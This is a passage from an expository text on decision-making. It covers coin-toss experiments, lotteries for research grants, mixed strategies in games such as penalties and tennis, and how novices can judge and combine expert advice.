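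The happiness result would be less reliable if happy people were especially likely to respond after heads. At six months, people whose friends rated them happier than average were 11 percentage points more likely to respond than less happy people after heads, and 12 points more likely after tails. Levitt found no sign of the bias, but this check covers only 478 people and could miss a moderate bias. He also compared people's own reports with their friends' reports. At two months, 61% of people said they had followed the coin on an important decision, and 57% of friends' reports matched the coin. At six months the two figures were almost the same.

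#### Could the coin affect mood directly?

A person who gets heads might feel encouraged and stay more cheerful even if she never quits her job. Someone hoping for heads might be disappointed by tails. In either case, Levitt's method would wrongly count an effect of the toss itself as an effect of the change.

Two of his results make this less likely. A direct effect on mood should be strongest soon after the toss, but the difference in happiness appeared at six months and not at two. A direct effect should also appear for less important decisions, unless it depends on the stakes, but the difference in happiness didn't appear for those decisions.

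One comparison in the 2016 paper is less reassuring. Before tossing, people said how likely they were to follow the coin. Among those facing important decisions, heads raised the share who had made a change at six months by 17.2 percentage points for people likely to follow it and by 6.4 for the others. If changes did the same good in both groups and the coin affected happiness only through them, heads should have raised happiness nearly three times as much in the first group. Levitt's estimates imply almost equal increases of about 0.26 and 0.21 points. But each has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the estimates are consistent with those assumptions being either true or false.

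#### Evidence about caution

Everyone in Levitt's experiment tossed a coin. He compared people the coin nudged towards a change with people it nudged towards staying put. He had no comparison group who thought their decisions over in the usual way, so he can't say whether tossing a coin works better than thinking.

If people judge their options well, those who are torn should be about equally happy on average whichever option they choose. Levitt's participants were happier if they made the change. He suggests that people may be "excessively cautious" about life-changing choices and wait until the case for change is stronger than it needs to be. The coin toss led some of them to make the change.

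If he is right, these people would do better to make the change without tossing a coin. Like Marta, they lose on average half the difference between their options by tossing, which is about 1.1 points of happiness when the difference is 2.15 points.

That advice can't cover every decision that Levitt classed as important. His six-month estimates are 5.2 points for quitting a job, 2.7 for ending a relationship and −0.5 for having a child. The job estimate has a 95% range from 0.7 to 9.7, so its size is very uncertain, and the estimate for having a child is too imprecise to show whether it made people more or less happy. These results give someone who has been torn for months about leaving a job some reason to lean towards leaving, but they don't favour either choice for someone torn about having a child.

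### Using a coin to find out what one wants

People can also toss a coin without intending to obey it. Ana could assign heads to the park flat and tails to the bakery flat, toss, and notice whether she is pleased or disappointed. If tails disappoints her, she takes the park flat. She can still use everything she knows, so she loses nothing by tossing.

Jaffé, Reutner and Greifeneder (2019), in *Catalyzing decisions*, suggest that when the coin points to one option, people imagine having it more vividly and feel more strongly about it. They would then feel satisfied or dissatisfied with the result and could choose accordingly. In two studies, using two different random aids, people did have stronger feelings after using one.

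Stronger feelings are useful only if they favour the better option. *This outcome feels right!*, a later paper on the same idea, links people's reactions to the coin with preferences they had stated earlier. This suggests the reactions aren't arbitrary, but people who can state a preference have less need of a coin. A harder test would be whether the reactions of people who say they have no preference predict how satisfied they are months later. Banks and Gamblin found that first thoughts predicted satisfaction better than a full score did, which gives some reason to expect that these reactions might too.

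The toss may also make people stop gathering information too soon. Maria Douneva, Jaffé and Rainer Greifeneder reported in 2019 that people wanted less additional information after a coin flip. This helps someone who has already learned everything useful she can, but it would hurt Marta if a pleasant feeling about "launch" led her to skip a survey worth €32,000.

Relief can also be hard to interpret. Someone who gets tails and is glad to keep her job may like the job, or she may just be glad to avoid a difficult conversation with her boss. If Levitt is right about caution, the second kind of relief will often lead her to stay when she would be happier leaving. She can try to tell the two kinds apart by imagining that she has already left and the coin has landed on the side for going back.

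## Random selection by institutions and against opponents

Someone choosing alone who tosses a coin loses, on average, half the difference in value between her two options, so she rarely has a good reason to do it. Institutions and players of games have better reasons. A hospital with one dose of a drug and two equally sick patients can draw lots because neither patient has the stronger claim. A research funder can draw lots because its judges are biased or can't tell close applications apart. A footballer taking a penalty can pick his side at random because a goalkeeper who knew his habits would save more shots.

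### When several people have equal claims

The philosopher John Broome argued in 1990 that fairness concerns claims, which are reasons to give something to a person because others owe it to her. When several people have equal claims and there isn't enough for everyone, drawing lots gives each person the same chance, and Broome counted that chance as partly satisfying her claim. In 2008 Oregon drew names from a waiting list of about 90,000 people because it could afford to offer public health insurance to only some of them.

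Someone who cares about fairness in this way can strictly prefer a coin toss to either option, which a person who maximises expected utility never does. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Expected utility theory can describe her only if "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Ben gets the treat because his mother picked him" count as different outcomes. Most parents would accept that description, but if an analyst may redescribe outcomes whenever a choice looks inconsistent, the theory no longer rules out any choice.

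A patient who loses the draw gets no medicine and may find little comfort in having had a chance, but the draw does protect her from an official who favours his friends. Serving people in order of arrival would also limit favouritism, but it helps those who hear the news first. The political theorist Peter Stone says a lottery's main effect is to keep reasons, both good and bad, out of a decision. This helps only after the official has used the good reasons, which is why funders usually screen applications before they draw.

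### When the judges are biased or unreliable

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed that scientists pick out the best grant applications and that a lottery then decide which of those to fund. They argued that review panels can't rank good applications accurately and that bias has a major influence on the results. Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Reply to "Funding by Lottery"*, later called bias perhaps the best argument for a lottery.

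There is good evidence that grant panels are unreliable near the cut-off. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reviews several studies of this. In one, Nicholas Graves and colleagues used the differences between Australian reviewers to simulate what other panels would have decided. Of the 620 funded grants, 59% would have missed out under some of the simulated panels. Only 9% of all 2,705 applications won funding under every one.

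The evidence on whether scores predict results is more mixed. Among 6,873 American grants for heart, lung and blood research, scores predicted barely better than chance which ones led to a highly cited paper. But Danielle Li and Leila Agha found in 2015 that, among more than 130,000 American health grants, projects with better scores produced more publications and citations. Both studies covered only funded projects, so they can't show how well panels separate good applications from bad ones over the whole range.

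Unreliable scores are a weaker reason for a lottery than they may seem, because funding the highest-scoring proposals does better on average than drawing lots, as long as the scores contain some information. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that a funder who knows how scores relate to quality, and wants the highest expected utility, never needs to randomise.

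A lottery can still save time. Suppose one of two close applications would produce £10,000 more in benefits than the other, and a panel that discussed them would pick it 55% of the time. The discussion is worth (0.55 − 0.5) × £10,000 = £500 more than a coin toss, which may be less than the cost of the panel's time. In *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (The Transmitter, 2026), Adrien Peyrache, a neuroscientist who reviews applications for Canada's main health funder, describes a panel that was discussing some applications for the fourth or fifth time.

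Bias is a separate problem because it disadvantages the same people repeatedly. A draw removes bias from the final selection, but not from the screening that decides who enters the draw.

### The British Academy's lottery

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has allocated its Small Research Grants partly by lot since 2022. These are worth up to £10,000 over two years. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026* (2026) describes the procedure:

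1. Assessors decide whether each application is good enough to fund, judging the proposal, the applicant's record, the method, the timetable and the costs.
2. Every application that passes enters a draw with the same chance of winning.
3. Unsuccessful applicants learn either which criteria they failed or that they passed and lost the draw.

An applicant who loses the draw may resubmit the same proposal once, but it has to pass the screening again. After the 2026 round, she must also skip a round before resubmitting.

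The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) compares the scheme before and after the change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per round | About 600 | Over 1,100 in the latest round |
| Asian or Asian British share of applications | 13% | 19% |
| Asian or Asian British share of awards | 11% | 17% |
| Black or Black British share of applications | 3% | 4% |
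| Black or Black British share of awards | 2% | 3% |
| Awards to independent scholars or institutions outside Oxford, Cambridge and London | 85% | 87% |

About 60% of applications pass the screening. In the 2025–26 round, the British Academy made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. If 60% passed in that round too, each application in the draw had roughly a one in three chance of an award.

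The awards became more diverse mainly because the applicants did. The Asian or Asian British share of applications rose by six percentage points, and so did the group's share of awards. In both periods, its share of awards was two points below its share of applications. A fair draw doesn't produce such a gap on average, so the more recent gap comes from the screening or from chance.

Applications might have risen after 2022 for other reasons. To allow for this, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the small grants scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships. They attribute about 500 extra applicants a year to the lottery. Numbers rose in every group they examined, and disproportionately among Asian and British Asian researchers. This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it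 assumes that, without the lottery, interest in small grants would have followed the same trend as interest in fellowships.

More applications also mean more work. If each takes ten hours to write, 500 more in a round take researchers 5,000 hours, and assessors still have to screen them all. A German foundation for university teaching avoided much of this work by holding the lottery first. Applicants sent in outlines of at most 1,500 characters, and the foundation drew 500 of them to write full proposals for review, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process 'improves women's success rates'*. The study behind that article, *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025), links the change to lower estimated costs and greater representation of women. This design saves the most time, but it discards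 applications before anyone has judged their quality.

#### What happened to the quality of the research

These figures don't show whether the lottery funds better or worse research. The British Academy's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements 2025-2026* (2026) gives an average of 2.5 publications per award, but no matching figure for grants chosen the old way. Even if it did, a difference between the two could come from the larger and more varied pool of applicants. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because many of the two-year projects hadn't finished.

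Researchers at the University of Oxford are collecting data on applicants' past and future work. Comparing the draw's winners with its losers is a fair test of what a grant does for a researcher, because chance alone decided who was in each group. It doesn't test whether a panel would have chosen better projects. To test that, assessors could privately rank the applications before the draw, and researchers could later check whether the higher-ranked winners did better.

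Such tests need many grants and a long follow-up. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, point out that a call with 100 applications and a 10% success rate yields only ten projects to compare. Major breakthroughs are rare and take years to recognise, while quicker measures such as publication counts may miss what funders care about. The Academy made 456 small grants in 2025–26, so it is better placed than most funders to run such a test.

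### When one proposal clearly beats another

A plain draw treats every application above the threshold alike, even when reviewers agree that one is much better than another. The University of Leeds used a lottery in 2023 for small grants to improve its research culture. Davies and Ingram surveyed the people involved for *Sceptics and champions*, and one applicant was frustrated that a lower-scoring proposal could win while theirs lost. Leeds had limited this risk by funding the six new proposals that met all six of its criteria. It held a draw for a single award only among six others that had missed one criterion.

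Suppose a funder has two grants to award among four proposals, all of which score above its threshold of 50. Reviewers disagree, so the funder gives each proposal a range of plausible scores.

| Proposal | Plausible range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 74–90 | 82 |
| B | 60–80 | 70 |
| C | 54–66 | 60 |
| D | 50–64 | 57 |

A's whole range is above those of C and D, so A clearly beats them both. Every other pair of ranges overlaps, so either proposal in those pairs could be the better one. A plain draw gives each proposal an even chance of winning one of the two grants. Half the time, A loses and C or D wins a grant, because B can take only one.

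The Swiss National Science Foundation uses the ranges to decide which proposals enter its draw. It sets a line at the best estimate for the last proposal it could afford, here B's 70. It funds proposals whose ranges lie entirely above the line, rejects those whose ranges lie entirely below it, and draws lots among the rest. In this example, it would fund A, reject C and D, and leave only B in the draw.

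Goldberg and his co-authors proposed another method in 2025, called MERIT. It chooses the probabilities that maximise the number of truly best proposals the funder can expect to pick if the true order turns out to be the least favourable one the ranges allow. In this example, A must be among the best two, since only B could be better. The other could be B, C or D. MERIT therefore funds A for certain and gives each of the others a one in three chance:

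| Method | Best two proposals funded, on average, in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Plain draw | ½ + ½ = 1 |
| Fund A and B | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| MERIT | 1 + ⅓ = 1⅓ |

This is why a funder may randomise even though a lottery can't raise expected utility. The funder is protecting itself against a bad case instead of maximising an average, as Marta did when she rolled a die to limit her regret. MERIT also never selects a proposal while rejecting one that clearly beats it.

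MERIT takes into account which ranges overlap but not by how much. D has the same chance as B here, although only the top of D's range reaches the bottom of B's. A funder that trusts its scores would think this wasteful. Oddly, adding a grant can also lower a proposal's chance. With one grant, A and B would each have a chance of one half, but with two, B's chance falls to one third. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no method can always achieve the best worst case and also avoid such drops.

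Another problem is that a small change in score can cause a sudden jump in an applicant's chance, an effect lotteries are supposed to reduce. If one generous review moved the top of C's range from 66 to 70, C would reach the Swiss line and share a draw with B, and its chance would rise from zero to a half. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah tested existing designs on real reviews in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) and found that changing one score by one point can shift an applicant's chance by more than 0.3.

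The 2026 paper's solution is a *clipped linear lottery*, in which the chance of funding rises steadily with the score. The funder picks a slope, then shifts all the chances up or down together until they add up to the number of grants. Chances above 100% count as 100%, and those below zero count as zero. With a slope of 4 percentage points per point of score, the chances in the example are:

- *A:* 4 × 82 − 216 = 112, so 100%
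- *B:* 4 × 70 − 216 = 64%
- *C:* 4 × 60 − 216 = 24%
- *D:* 4 × 57 − 216 = 12%

Raising D's score by one point raises its chance to only about 15%. A flatter slope would make the lottery even less sensitive to single reviews but give weak proposals a better chance. At 1 percentage point per point of score, A would have only a 65% chance and could again lose to a clearly weaker proposal. The choice of slope depends on whether the funder worries more about that outcome or about the influence of one reviewer.

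### Choosing among the runners-up

Some funders have tried a *golden ticket*, which lets one reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Their reasoning is that one enthusiast may have spotted something that the average score doesn't reflect. Wang compared golden tickets with a lottery and with funding proposals further down the panel's ranking.

The data come from the International Conference on Learning Representations, a computer science conference that publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Wang took 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020, and ranked them in several ways. Wang measured a paper's success by its citation percentile, which compares its citations over two years with those of papers submitted in the same year. The table shows the results of using each method to select extra papers equal to 10% of the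 number accepted.

| Method | Average citation percentile compared with a lottery | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 points higher | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 points higher | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | 1.1 points lower | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Choosing by one enthusiast's support did about as well as chance, and choosing by average score beat it by 7.75 points. When the number of extra places was only 1% of the number accepted, the average score's lead over the lottery grew to 10.7 points.

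Reviewers' average scores therefore contain useful information even about papers they rejected, and a lottery discards it. The loss is moderate, at about a quarter of the typical spread in citation percentiles. This figure may overstate the loss from a grant lottery, because Wang drew from all the rejected papers, while funders usually draw only from applications that passed a screening. Reviewers of a finished paper can also see its results, which a grant panel can't.

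The study doesn't settle the whole case for golden tickets. Wang could trace citations for only 70% of the rejected papers, and no reviewer in the data actually held a ticket. A reviewer with only one ticket might use it more carefully than she gives high scores. Supporters also hope for a few exceptional discoveries, which an average citation percentile could easily miss.

### Opponents who learn

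Computer science conferences also use chance to decide who reviews which paper, partly to stop groups of researchers from arranging to review one another's work favourably. Randomising makes the assignments harder to predict, so no member of a group can count on getting a friend's paper. This benefit does not depend on equal claims or noisy scores.

The simplest example is a game called *matching pennies*. Ana and Ben each show a coin. Ana wins €1 from Ben if the coins match, and Ben wins €1 from her if they don't. Suppose Ana shows heads 60% of the time. Once Ben notices, he always shows tails, and Ana's average result per round is

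0.4 × €1 − 0.6 × €1 = −€0.20

If she shows heads with probability *p* greater than one half, she loses an average of 2*p* − 1 per round to an opponent who notices. If *p* is exactly one half, she loses nothing on average, whatever Ben does. A plan that assigns probabilities to moves is called a *mixed strategy*. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every two-player game with finitely many moves, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees the best result she can secure against any opponent.

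A player has to mix choices in the right proportions and also make each one unpredictable from the ones before it. If Ana strictly alternates heads and tails, she shows each half the time, but an opponent who sees the pattern wins every round.

Ana gains nothing by randomising against an opponent who isn't paying attention. If Ben shows heads 60% of the time out of habit, she should show heads every round and win an average of €0.20 a round. Playing half and half would protect her, but she would earn nothing on average. It takes about 200 rounds to detect a 60% habit reliably, so a mixed strategy matters most when people meet often or when opponents can study records of earlier games.

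#### Penalty kicks

The best proportions aren't always half and half. A penalty takes so little time to reach the goal that the goalkeeper has to choose a side at about the same moment as the kicker. Most kickers shoot better to one side, which for a right-footed player is usually his left. The economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 penalties from professional matches in a 2003 article and found these scoring rates:

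| | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's stronger side | Goalkeeper dives to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the stronger side | 70% | 93% |
| Kick to the weaker side | 95% | 58% |

Let *k* be the share of kicks to the stronger side. A goalkeeper who always dives that way concedes 70k + 95(1 − k), and one who always dives the other way concedes 93k + 58(1 − k). The kicker is safe from a goalkeeper who knows his habits when these are equal:

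95 − 25k = 58 + 35k, so k = 37/60, or about 62%

Kickers actually chose their stronger side 60% of the time. The same calculation for goalkeepers gives 58%, which matches how often they dived to that side. Averages could hide individual habits, so Palacios-Huerta also examined players with at least 30 penalties. Most scored, or conceded, at statistically similar rates on both sides, and their choices didn't depend noticeably on their earlier ones. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Tim Groseclose had reached broadly similar conclusions in 2002 with 459 penalties from France and Italy.

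#### Tennis serves

In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders tested the theory on ten matches between top tennis players. A server who mixes well should win equally often when serving to the receiver's left and right, because otherwise he could gain by serving to the better side more often. They divided the points into 40 groups by match, server and the side of the court he served from. The difference in winning rates between left and right was statistically significant in only one group, no more than chance would produce. But the players switched between left and right too often, as people usually do when they try to be random, so a receiver could in principle have predicted their serves a little.

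These tests would miss many real mistakes. With 80 serves split equally between the sides, and a server who wins two-thirds of his points, the winning rates have to differ by about 21 percentage points to be significantly different. Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders later examined nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches. Men's winning rates were very close to the theory's predictions and women's were somewhat less close. Higher-ranked players were closer to the predictions than lower-ranked ones.

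This skill may not carry over to other settings. In 2010 Levitt, John List and David Reiley had professional footballers, poker players and bridge players play unfamiliar games in which the best strategy was to randomize among moves. The players did no better than students usually do. Someone who wants to be unpredictable outside her own field should probably use a die or a random-number generator instead of her sense of what looks random.

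### Did divination randomise hunting?

A random device could help people even if they didn't think of it as random. The Naskapi of Quebec and Labrador heated the shoulder blade of a caribou over a fire and read the cracks and burns to decide where to hunt. In 1957 the sociologist Omar Khayyam Moore suggested that this kept them from returning too often to places where they had done well. Hunters who keep returning to the same places may use up the game there, and the surviving animals may learn to stay away. The cracks didn't depend on where earlier hunts had succeeded, so following them could break the habit.

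Nobody has tested the idea properly. A test would need records of the directions the bones gave, where the hunters went and what they caught. The cracks may not have been very random, since the shape of a bone affects how it splits, and a diviner who already had a view could read it into the marks. The Field Museum's catalogue record *shoulder blade* quotes an account of the closely related Montagnais of Lake St. John, who also consulted oracles about the weather, illness and personal matters. Unpredictable answers don't help with those questions, so avoiding predictable hunting can't be the whole explanation for the practice, though it could still have been a useful side effect.

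Randomising would also have hurt hunters' chances whenever they had good information. If tracks gave a 70% chance that the herd was to the north, picking one of four directions at random would have cut the chance of going the right way to 25%. Moore's explanation is most plausible when hunters had no recent signs to follow. Anthropologists have also disputed his account of the practice. Adrian Tanner, who studied Cree hunters in Quebec, interpreted their divination differently in 1979, and Lothar Vollweiler and Alison Sanchez challenged Moore's argument directly in 1983.

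## Which experts to follow, and how far

People usually consult an expert, rather than a coin or an oracle bone, because they expect the advice to depend on the facts. *Deference* means following the recommendation of another person, body or formula because of who or what it is, without checking the reasons. It spares the chooser the work of becoming an expert. How well it serves her depends on how often the adviser is wrong, and in which direction.

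### What an adviser is worth

We can value an adviser in the same way as a market survey. Suppose a consultant, Felix, recommends launching 80% of the products that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail. These are the survey's error rates from the launch example, so his advice is worth the same €32,000 to Marta. A second consultant, Petra, also recommends 80% of the good products, but she recommends 60% of the bad ones too. Here is what she would say about 100 products with the grinder's prospects:

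| | Petra says launch | Petra says don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Would fail | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

If Marta launches only when Petra recommends it, she can expect

(32 × €200,000 − 36 × €100,000) ÷ 100 = €28,000

That is €8,000 more than the €20,000 she expects from launching without advice. Petra recognises good products as often as Felix does, but her advice is worth only a quarter as much because she gives too few warnings.

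If an adviser recommends a fraction *a* of the good products and a fraction *b* of the bad ones, the advice is worth 80a − 60b − 20 thousand euros to Marta. If this value is negative, she does better to launch regardless of the advice.

An adviser who is right more often can be worth less, as with the bank's rules for spotting card fraud. Someone who recommends 40% of the good products and 20% of the bad ones judges 64 products in 100 correctly, while Petra judges 56 correctly. But his advice is worth 32 − 12 − 20 = 0, because the profit Marta loses on the good products he rejects cancels out the losses she avoids on the bad ones.

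### Where experts judge accurately

Advisers rarely publish their error rates, so a chooser often has to judge an expert's likely accuracy from the kind of work they do. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting mistakes in intuitive judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuitions served them well. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they largely agreed about when to trust expert intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to offer valid *cues*, observable facts that help predict an outcome. The expert also needs an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, which is easier with good feedback.

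Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found cues that weren't yet in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. Experienced fire commanders, whose first idea is usually a good one, also do well by satisficing. Klein found that they usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and used it if they saw no problem.

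A stock trader gets plenty of feedback but has few valid cues, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect that information. Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century doctor believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he infected them.

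In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed studies of many occupations. He found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, people who select staff and college admissions officers. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud, so a client should ask about the task and not just the profession.

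An expert's confidence is little help in deciding whether to follow their advice. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy or repetitive. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he went on feeling just as certain.

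Political forecasting is the best-known failure of expert judgment. In 2005 Philip Tetlock published a study of 284 experts whose forecasts he had collected since the 1980s. They predicted distant political events no better than untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that large historical developments are too complex to foresee. Tetlock's later work suggests that predictability depends on the time span. From 2011 he and Barbara Mellers ran forecasting tournaments with questions that mostly had answers within a year, and the best forecasters in one year tended to stay well ahead in the next. Finding a good forecaster is therefore more likely to help with a question about next spring than with one about 2045.

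### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those from simple statistical formulas. The forecast outcomes included success at university and repeat offending. The formulas used only part of the information the professionals had, but they were more accurate in almost every study.

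William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart*, the formula did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 65 were ties. So a formula is often no more accurate than an expert, but it is seldom less accurate and usually costs less than the expert's time.

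Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who judged from personality test results whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He estimated how much weight each clinician gave to the test's 11 scales, then used those weights to predict that clinician's verdicts on new patients. He compared both the predictions and the verdicts with the patients' actual diagnoses. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It added nothing to what the clinician knew, but it applied the same weights every time, while the clinician's judgement varied from case to case. In another study, experienced software professionals estimated the work needed for the same task twice, and their estimates differed by as much as 71%.

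Later research has mostly reached the same conclusion. In 2013 Nathan Kuncel and colleagues combined studies of hiring and university admissions in which experts and formulas used the same information about each applicant. The formulas' predictions of job performance correlated 0.44 with actual performance, compared with 0.28 for the experts' predictions. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported an exception, in which untrained people predicted whether defendants would reoffend as accurately as a commercial program did. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and got nearly the same result. But those participants had learned the correct answer after each case. When the researchers withheld the answers, which judges in effect don't get either, people were much less accurate than the statistical models.

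Meehl himself described when an expert should overrule a formula. A formula may predict that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay at home. Experts can notice rare facts that no formula includes, but they tend to find such exceptions too often. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a job test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could overrule the test's recommendations, but those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Although the managers had met the applicants and could have used what they learned, their exceptions made the results worse on average.

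These comparisons come mainly from settings with many past cases and fairly stable conditions. Behavioral Scientist leaves open whether formulas still do better when conditions change. Marta has a more basic problem, because she doesn't have data on a thousand earlier coffee grinders to build a formula from.

### How a novice can choose an expert

Someone who knows little about a subject can't judge experts by whether their opinions seem correct. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five other kinds of evidence to use when two experts disagree: their arguments, the opinions of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of bias, and past results.

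A novice often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but she can follow some of a debate between two experts. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, she has some reason to think the first knows more. Goldman warns that polish and quick replies are weaker signs, since a coach can teach both. Credentials show that established members of a field were satisfied with someone's training. They are only as reliable as the field, and a novice can't use them to detect a bias that its members share.

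Bias is sometimes easier to detect than competence. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have funded the more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone distorted the results. But a reader learns little from a verdict that a source gives 95% of the time. If 40 out of 100 drugs deserve a good report and a source gives one to 95, at most 40 of those 95 reports are right, or about 42%. Petra's recommendations would have the same problem if she earned a fee for managing every launch she recommended.

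Goldman thinks past results may be the best evidence of expertise, because novices can often check predictions they could never have made. Few people can work out today whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who gets several such dates right almost certainly has a method for predicting eclipses.

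Most advisers make predictions that are much easier to get right by luck. On questions with two equally likely answers, someone who guesses will get at least seven out of ten right 17% of the time. If Marta looks at ten consultants who all guess, the chance that at least one has a record that good is about 85%. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 50 forecasts to distinguish an adviser who is right 70% of the time from a guesser, and about 180 to distinguish her from an adviser who is right 60% of the time. Marta can therefore learn little about a consultant's skill from six launches. She also needs to compare an adviser's record with the results of following a simple rule. When 60% of products fail, an adviser who always says "don't launch" is right 60% of the time.

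*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is a more pessimistic response to Goldman, and argues for giving up trying to solve his puzzle. That may be right for someone who only wants a justified opinion, but Marta has to launch or not, and staying undecided amounts to not launching. Even weak evidence about which consultant knows more can help her, provided it is easy to get.

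#### What experts choose for themselves

A novice can also look at what experts buy for themselves. In the United States in 2013, the pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own, with the same dose of the same active ingredient. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, matched records of household purchases with a survey of shoppers' jobs and knowledge. When buying headache remedies, the average shopper chose a national brand 26% of the time, compared with 9% for pharmacists.

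Pharmacists might have bought the cheaper tablets because they had different incomes or got discounts at work. The researchers controlled for income, other personal characteristics, and the shop chain, area and time of purchase. Occupation still had a sizeable effect, including among people who no longer had a job. Shoppers who could name the active ingredients also bought more store brands, whatever their job.

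For salt, sugar and baking soda, chefs chose store brands 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average shopper. But over 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef lowered the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average. For most groceries, even professionals seem to think the national brand is worth paying for, or simply like it. Expertise also mattered mostly within its own field, as health workers were no more likely than others to buy store-brand salt.

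Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that a brand would benefit experts and other shoppers equally. That assumption is reasonable for aspirin, though they admit that a tablet may work better for someone who believes in it. The assumption is less reasonable for choosing a flat or a career, because an expert's tastes and finances may differ from the novice's.

Comparing what advisers do for themselves with what they do for clients can also reveal a conflict of interest. Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson reported in 2008 that American estate agents sold their own houses for 3.7% more than similar houses they sold for clients, and kept their own on the market about nine and a half days longer. An agent who keeps 1.5% of the price earns only €150 from an extra €10,000, so she has little reason to hold out for it for a client. Like Simon's house seller, she has an aspiration level, and she sets it higher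 when the money is hers. Ana would learn more from finding out where her letting agent lives than from asking which of the two flats he would rent himself.

### Asking several experts

If Marta can't tell which of several advisers is best, she can follow the majority. Suppose three are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right about 78% of the time. With five such advisers, this rises to about 84%. If the three always agree, following the majority is no better than asking one of them, and she gets the right answer 70% of the time.

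Goldman makes the same point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence. In the grinder example, a 40% chance of success means odds of 2 to 3. If an adviser recommends 70% of good products and 30% of bad ones, his recommendation to launch multiplies those odds by 7/3 and raises the chance to 61%. A recommendation from a second, independent adviser of the same quality multiplies the odds by 7/3 again and raises the chance to 78%. If the second adviser always repeats the first, the chance stays at 61%.

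The figure also stays at 61% if the second consultant agrees with the first only 80% of the time, as long as she is equally likely to agree whether he is right or wrong. Her opinion adds information only if she can sometimes notice his mistakes, for example by running her own test or by listening to his reasons and looking for flaws. Two consultants who rely on the same market report will share its errors even if they have never met. Marta can at least avoid adding to the problem by not telling the second consultant what the first one said.

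A majority vote can also mislead when some advisers are much better than others. If one adviser is right 90% of the time, two are each right 60% of the time, and all three are independent, their majority is right only 79% of the time. Marta would do better to follow the best adviser alone, if she knows who it is. When both answers are equally likely to begin with, the best adviser's opinion multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen answer by 9, while each weaker adviser's opinion multiplies them by 1.5. It would take six weaker advisers, all disagreeing with the best one, to outweigh the best one's opinion.

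### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Once a chooser has found a good expert, she has to decide what to do with her own opinion. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that she should let the expert's verdict replace it. Linda Zagzebski extended his account of political authority to belief in a 2012 book. She says someone who accepts an authority still has her own reasons but no longer uses them. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it may know she is in a hurry, but she doesn't weigh that against the law.

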